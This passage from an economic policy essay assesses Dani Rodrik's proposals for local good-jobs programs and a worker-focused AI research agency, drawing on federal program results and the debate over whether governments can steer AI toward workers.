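Critics of industrial policy usually say that governments cannot pick winners and that firms will capture the programs meant to guide them. On the first point, Rodrik replies that some failures are inevitable, as they are for venture capitalists. A program succeeds if its good projects are worth more than its bad ones cost. Officials mainly need to drop the failures in time, as with ARPA-W's projects.

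He concedes that they did not do this with Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after the Department of Energy guaranteed $535 million of its loans. Solyndra's panels did not use silicon, so they could compete only while silicon was expensive. Silicon prices had begun to collapse before the department approved the guarantee. But the Obama administration had made the company a showcase, and the president had praised it on a visit, which made support hard to withdraw. Solyndra also spent heavily on lobbying, and its main private investor was an important Obama fundraiser.

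Rodrik points out that critics who mention Solyndra seldom mention Tesla, which received $465 million in loan support from the same department in 2009. Tesla repaid the loan early and became a leading maker of electric cars.

This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the program by Solyndra alone, but the comparison with venture capital has limits. A venture capitalist owns part of each company, so one success can cover many losses, while a lender gets back only the loan and interest, however valuable the borrower becomes. The case for a lending program that loses money on its failures therefore has to rest on benefits to society, such as cleaner air. For the local programs, that benefit would be the good-jobs externality, which nobody has measured well.

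A local program would risk less money on each firm, since a failed training course for a grocer costs far less than the $535 million at stake in Solyndra. But the political problem could recur on a smaller scale, because a mayor who has praised a local employer may not want to drop it. Rodrik wants senior politicians to back the local official so that other agencies will cooperate, but at Solyndra such backing helped keep a failing project going.

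### Which firm would hear no?

Wendy Edelberg, then director of The Hamilton Project, asked Rodrik at the launch to imagine two people coming to the local official for help, and to explain why the official would say yes to one and no to the other. He answered by describing existing federal programs and the general exchange of services for jobs. (The Brookings Institution's transcript attributes much of this answer to Mary Kay Henry, but it is evidently his.) Edelberg asked again for an example of a firm whose jobs would not be good enough. Rodrik discussed ways to measure job quality and said each community would develop its own standard and revise it over time, but he did not name or describe such a firm.

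Choosing which employers to support is hard because those with bad jobs have the most room to improve. An official who can fund one more firm might have to choose between a warehouse that loses most of its staff every year but promises large improvements and a clinic that already treats its staff well but promises only a few more jobs. Under Rodrik's design, the official can drop the warehouse later if it doesn't make the promised improvements, but has no rule for choosing between the two at the start.

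### Two federal trials

In 2022, Rodrik said two programs in the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic recovery law, came closest to his idea. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Commerce Department, ran both the $500 million Good Jobs Challenge and the $1 billion Build Back Better Regional Challenge.

The Good Jobs Challenge paid 32 local partnerships to train people and place them with employers. The Economic Development Administration (2025) counted nearly 13,000 placements by September 2024 and expected more than 50,000 by 2027. *Three Employer Engagement Models From the Good Jobs Challenge* (Cohen and Cherkaski, 2026) reports more than 25,000 by January 2026. At that pace, the total would reach 50,000 in late 2028. Cohen and Cherkaski work for JFF, which supports the grantees under the program, so their assessment is not independent.

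The Alaska Primary Care Association made the kind of revision that Rodrik hopes for. It found that its early training, which training providers had designed, was not producing the results it wanted. It then had health care employers design the courses instead, and placements improved.

Boston is a useful case because its grant covered health care and child care as well as clean energy. The Good Jobs Metro Boston Coalition (2026) reports about 3,544 placements through the third quarter of 2026, funded by $23 million in federal money and $24 million from the city. That is roughly $13,000 per placement, far below Slattery and Zidar's figure of $107,000 per promised job. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a placement may fill a vacancy that already existed, while the subsidies Slattery and Zidar studied were meant to bring new jobs.

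The pay is also modest. When the program had placed 8,700 people, Work Shift's *Community Colleges Emerge as Key Players in Good Jobs Challenge* reported that most were earning at least $15 an hour, nearly double the median before they enrolled, and some earned more than $40. But full-time work at $15 an hour pays about $31,000 a year, less than the median for the home-care aides whose jobs Rodrik wants to improve. As the Los Angeles care project showed, without a comparison group it is also hard to know how much of an improvement a program caused.

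The program mostly changed workers' skills, while Rodrik is mainly concerned with the jobs employers offer. One partner came closer to the exchange he proposes, of public services for good jobs. According to the Health & Medicine Policy Research Group's *Good Jobs Challenge Final Report* (2026), its public health partnership allocated $1 million to train 300 people and offered employers free advice on workplace equity, so that the trainees would get good jobs.

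The Regional Challenge gave 21 coalitions money for research, buildings, training and business support. Gallardo, Wiltse and Sanders surveyed the coalitions every quarter until June 2025 for *Measuring Outcomes and Regional Transformation of the Build Back Better Regional Challenge* (2025). The coalitions reported 3,388 new jobs, 4,578 retained jobs and more than 6,600 trainees placed in work. They also reported attracting $4.3 billion, though this includes money that others had only announced or earmarked.

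The $1 billion comes to about $295,000 per new job, or $126,000 per job if retained jobs are counted too. The eventual cost per job may be lower, since new laboratories and industrial parks could produce jobs for years. Gallardo and colleagues, whose work the EDA funded, concluded that thousands of workers got jobs they would not otherwise have had, but they had no comparison group to support that conclusion. Their results also provide little evidence about services, because nearly all the industries they matched to the coalitions are in manufacturing, energy, farming or other natural resources. Business and finance is the only one that is clearly a service industry.

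### Scale and local capacity

Mary Kay Henry, the union president, supported a service-sector policy at the launch but doubted that local officials could achieve much alone. She said an official might award a clean-energy project to the bidder with better jobs and still do nothing for the fast-food workers and home-care aides nearby. The town may have given McDonald's or Walmart a tax break long ago and has few ways left to influence them. Fast food, retail and care employ about 16 million people, by her figures in the Brookings Institution's transcript. Even if the Good Jobs Challenge met its final target of 53,000 placements, and all of them were in those industries, it would reach about one in 300 of these workers.

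Rodrik's services would give officials a new way to influence employers, but it might not work well on those Henry had in mind. Henry told the same audience that many service firms have settled for low productivity and high turnover and make up for both with low pay. Such firms have little reason to offer better jobs in exchange for a training course. For small firms that are hard to unionize, he suggested bargaining that sets minimum terms for a whole sector.

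Local organizations also differ in their ability to run such programs. *The U.S. Place Based Policy Supply Chain* (Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu, 2025) estimates that American governments were spending about $100 billion a year to help particular places even before Biden's programs. This total is broader than Bartik's and includes community colleges and small-business loans. Much of the money passes through local development agencies, nonprofits and partnerships, which must win grants and follow demanding rules. The paper's preliminary evidence suggests that some of the neediest places lack organizations that can do this.

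This is a problem for the competition in Rodrik's 2022 proposal, which could send money to the best-organized towns instead of those with the fewest good jobs. The Regional Challenge gave each of its 60 finalists $500,000 to improve its bid, according to the Economic Development Administration's *$1B Build Back Better Regional Challenge*, but this did not help places that could not reach the final. In five of ten quarterly surveys, even the winning coalitions on average disagreed that all their members had enough capacity.

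Both programs are now ending. The Economic Development Administration (EDA) lists all Regional Challenge activities as completed. Its *Good Jobs Challenge* page says there will be no more competitions after a final $25 million round, which added eight grants in January 2025. NADO's *FY 2026 Funding Signed into Law* reports that Congress gave the whole agency $466 million for 2026. That is less than the total for the first round of Good Jobs grants.

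The Economic Development Administration continues one part of this approach by paying partnerships of employers and trainers to prepare people for jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Development Administration* (2026) reports that the agency launched an AI Upskill Accelerator in May 2026, with $25 million for five to eight grants. Like the Good Jobs Challenge, the accelerator funds such partnerships, but its training is in AI skills.

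## Whether governments can steer AI toward workers

ARPA-W could work only if officials could tell in advance which technologies would help workers, and if funding those technologies changed what employers used. Economists have debated both points since 2022, but mostly in response to proposals other than Rodrik's. The fullest recent one is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, which The Hamilton Project published in February 2026. It doesn't cite Rodrik, although The Hamilton Project also published his proposal and he based much of it on Acemoglu's work. The paper's critics, Joshua Gans and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, don't mention Rodrik either. But any objection to choosing worker-friendly technology in advance also applies to ARPA-W.

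### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise pays well only when an employer needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while learning to be a controller takes years.

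They then imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024:

- The Automator watches through a helmet camera and tells an untrained person what to do. Airlines would no longer need to pay for a certified mechanic's skills.
- The Assistant studies a mechanic's photographs and test data, suggests what to check next and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics can take on harder faults, but novices can also compete for work that only veterans used to do.
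- Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers take nobody's job.

The same reasoning produces five kinds of technological change, which they illustrate mostly with electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: speeds up people's existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
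| Capital-augmenting: improves an existing machine | Faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating: takes over people's tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less expert people do experts' tasks | Fingertip blood-oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: adds work that requires new expertise | Fiber-optic networks | Up | Yes |

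Faster tools get an ambiguous rating because prices may fall by more than output rises, which would lower pay. New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for skills that few people have yet. They have also been common, with more than six in ten American workers in 2018 employed in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

But new tasks don't always go to the people who need them. Since 1980, much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree. A technology could therefore count as unambiguously pro-worker without helping a cashier.

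The classification also fits awkwardly with ARPA-W. Rodrik's example of AI for nurses is the kind of tool his checklist favors, but Acemoglu and colleagues would call it expertise-leveling and rate it ambiguous.

### Why the market might build the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms might not want pro-worker tools without government help, even if the tools raise productivity. The most precise reason concerns workers who earn a premium over what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value and pays $60 in wages, including a $15 premium. A machine that makes the workers easy to replace removes the premium but cuts output to $95. The owners' share rises from $40 to $50, so they buy the machine even though the firm now produces less. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn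 high premiums.

The remaining reasons are looser. Big AI companies know how to build and sell automation software, start-ups hope to sell to those companies or be bought by them, and much of the field's highest goal is to build machines that outperform people at everything. The three economists acknowledge that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes to argue that it is too much.

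Two of their nine policy suggestions, research grants and DARPA-style prizes, resemble ARPA-W. The grants would fund research on how AI and people can work together well. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. They are less sure that the failure of many publicly funded firms would be politically tolerable in the United States. Prizes also need a rule for choosing winners, so they would share ARPA-W's difficulty in measuring effects on jobs.

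Another suggestion is that Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI tools. This would address a weakness in Rodrik's plan, since ARPA-W would have no guaranteed buyers. Public insurance pays for 43 percent of American health spending, or $2.1 trillion in 2023. Government payments have influenced health care technology before. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within a decade. This approach seems more promising than a research agency alone, though it would work only in sectors where the government pays much of the bill.

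### The case against choosing in advance

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, begins with the definition of a pro-worker technology, which is supposed to give workers new capabilities and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make that capability less valuable.

The difficulty is clearest with expertise-leveling tools. Suppose 10 specialists earn $150,000 each and 20 technicians earn $50,000 each. A new tool lets the technicians do the specialists' work, and everyone's pay settles at $75,000. The technicians gain $500,000 in total and the specialists lose $750,000, so total pay falls even though two-thirds of the workers are better off. Gans points out that education has a similar effect. Literacy paid very well when few people could read and write, yet nobody argues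 that universal schooling was bad for workers.

Gans then turns to a proposed AI tool that would diagnose each pupil's difficulties and suggest lessons to the teacher. Acemoglu and his two colleagues say it might make teachers more effective and lead schools to hire more of them. They add in an endnote that the tool does not exist yet and that they are helping to develop it. Gans notes the word "might" and says the tool could equally let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling. He concludes that economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. He finds no clear link between such a failure and most of the nine policies.

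The first objection shows a tension in the definition, but not a contradiction. Demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. U.S. statisticians did not recognize data science as an occupation until 2018, but by 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that technologies outside their definition can be good for society, so they could put education in the ambiguous category and still support it.

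Gans's point about prediction is harder to answer, and the three economists' own examples support him. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon's Flex app directs and monitors delivery drivers. The economists call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker, though they guess that the two use much the same technology. They can't say whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex, and an ARPA-W official reviewing a prototype would know even less.

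AEI builds on Gans's critique with a historical argument. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. GPS helped create ride-hailing. Planners who design technology around today's jobs may prevent work that nobody has thought of yet, and AEI thinks businesses are better placed than officials to discover it. The 1940 comparison strengthens this argument, since no official then could have listed the specialties most people would work in by 2018.

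AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually, but that can take a long time. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Ride-hailing created many jobs, but the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the average income in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. These outcomes were also hard to predict, so there is little historical reason to trust either planners or the market to protect the workers affected.

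Like Gans, AEI asks what market failure would justify steering. Rodrik had already offered an answer in 2022, the good-jobs externality. Like pollution, it affects people outside the transaction, but it benefits them instead of harming them. But nobody has measured it, and it doesn't help an official choose between two prototypes.

Acemoglu and Autor made fairly modest claims when launching the paper. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said steering would not work if the government had to do it alone, and that researchers in the industry would have to change their priorities. Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly".

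### When steering would be worthwhile

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, set aside the difficulty of prediction and ask when steering would benefit society. In their model, an innovation is more desirable if it complements labor, if labor accounts for a large part of the cost of the goods involved, and if the workers it helps are relatively poor. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) derive a rule for the simplest case, in which the government cannot redistribute income:

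subsidy = effect on the wage × covariance between the labor each person supplies and the value of an extra dollar to that person

The covariance is positive when poorer people do most of the work in question, because an extra dollar matters more to them. This would justify subsidizing a tool that raises home-care aides' pay and taxing one that lowers it.

Steering AI toward workers is worth more where the safety net works badly, because a government with an efficient one can send poorer people money directly. As technology makes labor less valuable, the value of steering first rises and then falls. Suppose a worker gets $10,000 a year from sources other than work, steering raises pay by 10 percent, and the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income. As pay falls, the benefit of steering grows until pay reaches about $10,000, because the worker needs each extra dollar more. Below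 that, the benefit shrinks because a 10 percent raise adds too few dollars.

| Pay without steering | Raise from steering | Value of an extra dollar | Value of the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | 1.0 | 4,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | 2.8 | 5,600 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| $5,000 | $500 | 11.1 | 5,600 |
| $2,000 | $200 | 17.4 | 3,500 |

A 10 percent raise adds fewer dollars when pay is lower, but at first it does more good because the worker needs each dollar more. Below $10,000, the raise is too small to do much good. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should shift toward redistribution once pay falls below such a point.

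In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests that applicants for public AI research money might have to assess how their inventions would affect different kinds of workers. This would give existing agencies part of ARPA-W's mission, and they would face the same forecasting problem. He sees steering as a way to give governments time to prepare other ways to share income, such as a universal payment that grows with the income from machines.

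### Collaboration and automation in late 2026

Acemoglu and colleagues also predict that AI will usually be better at collaborating with people than at automating their work. They reason that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, since people wouldn't accept a spreadsheet that invents numbers. A collaborative tool, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful without being infallible.

Recent results at OpenAI count against this reasoning, at least for research. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

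An agent that fails more than half the time can still replace a good deal of labor if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. With a 46 percent success rate, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours of human time, a saving of 29 percent. At March's success rate, the saving would have been only 6 percent.

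The researcher doing the checking still contributes expertise, and OpenAI may respond by doing more research instead of employing fewer people. Success also varied by task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models. The prediction looks safer for work in which mistakes are dangerous or hard to notice, and for physical work such as bathing a client or changing a bandage. That includes much of the home care that Rodrik hopes to improve.

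Acemoglu remained skeptical of rapid automation in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he expects AI to fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. He points to speech recognition, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for two decades. Slow adoption may still hold back AI in much of the economy. He also describes AI's achievements in coding as confined to laboratory conditions, but OpenAI's agents are already doing the company's everyday research.

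A pilot in Utah bears more directly on Rodrik's hope that AI would let nurses do more. It began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The pilot shifts this task from physicians to software without giving nurses a larger role.

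Utah's pilot covers only one condition and a short list of topical treatments, so it provides little evidence about medical jobs in general. But it supports Rodrik's view that governments influence the direction of technology. Utah did so by deciding who or what may prescribe. It could instead have allowed nurses to prescribe with the help of similar software, which would probably have mattered more to them than a federal research grant.

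### How Rodrik's own view has moved

Rodrik argued for better work in a November 2025 *New York Times* essay, "What Even Is a 'Good' Job?" He discussed technology in "Consumers or Workers First?", a Project Syndicate column of 12 March 2026 that Social Europe also published as *Beyond Affordability* (2026). Much of the column is about the American left's new interest in affordability. Rodrik repeats that people value work for more than its pay, and argues that policy should serve them as workers as well as consumers. He cites the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues for the claim that firms have distorted incentives to choose technology that controls workers. He argues that AI could instead give workers more autonomy and responsibility, again using long-term care as his example.

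A letter on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, *Dani Rodrik, Like Many a Protectionist, Confuses Means With Ends* (2026), responds to that column and accuses Rodrik of posing a false choice between consumers and workers. It argues that work has meaning only because its results improve people's lives; otherwise, digging holes and refilling them would be as good as any other job. But Rodrik says in the column that policymakers need not choose between consumers and workers, and he wants technology that raises productivity. The letter's criticism is stronger against his remark that good jobs can justify rules that sacrifice some efficiency, though his example is construction safety, which is a benefit in itself.

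A month later, Rodrik (2026), in *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us*, was more optimistic about what AI could do for less-educated workers. He wrote that AI, unlike many earlier technologies, is "uniquely positioned" to help people with fewer skills, for example by giving junior customer-service agents the benefit of their senior colleagues' experience. In 2022 he had expected new technology to keep displacing these workers unless the government intervened. If AI on the market already helps them, the government has less reason to set up a federal agency to invent tools for that purpose.

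Rodrik's own experience is less reassuring. He reports that AI does in under half an hour a job that would take a research assistant several days. This makes Rodrik, a Harvard professor, more productive, but it may leave the assistant with less work.

Rodrik now considers the risk that people will stop thinking for themselves a greater danger than lost jobs. He draws on a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who work out a problem also add to the knowledge that others can use. If AI gives them good answers without the effort, they learn less, and the common stock of knowledge shrinks. In the extreme case, that stock disappears, along with the material that AI depends on. Rodrik grants that this is only a theoretical possibility for now but insists the danger is real.

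Rodrik proposes professional norms, disclosure of how researchers use AI, and new regulation as remedies. He also looks to the Partnership on AI to develop general principles. He joined the nonprofit's steering committee on AI and labor in 2026. The column does not mention ARPA-W or any other research agency.

### Steering as one policy among several

Other policy thinkers give steering a smaller role. In Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), "steers" are one of four parts of a framework for AI and work, alongside brakes, buffers and shifts. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI will affect workers unevenly and calls for targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping intervention. Rodrik's revisable agreements with firms fit that advice better than a national attempt to redirect technology does.

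Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues in *On AI* (2026) that if AI causes major job losses, the government should aim for full employment. He objects to a universal basic income because its supporters in Silicon Valley present it as a way to cope with permanently higher joblessness, and he sees the newer proposals for an "AI dividend" as versions of the same idea. Korinek, by contrast, would gradually phase out work if machines could do nearly all of it more cheaply.

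Under full employment, employers have trouble hiring and have to compete on pay and conditions, though this would not make every job a good one. Rodrik said in 2022 that his programs would need a tight labor market. A government can also pursue a tight labor market without predicting how employers will use a new device.
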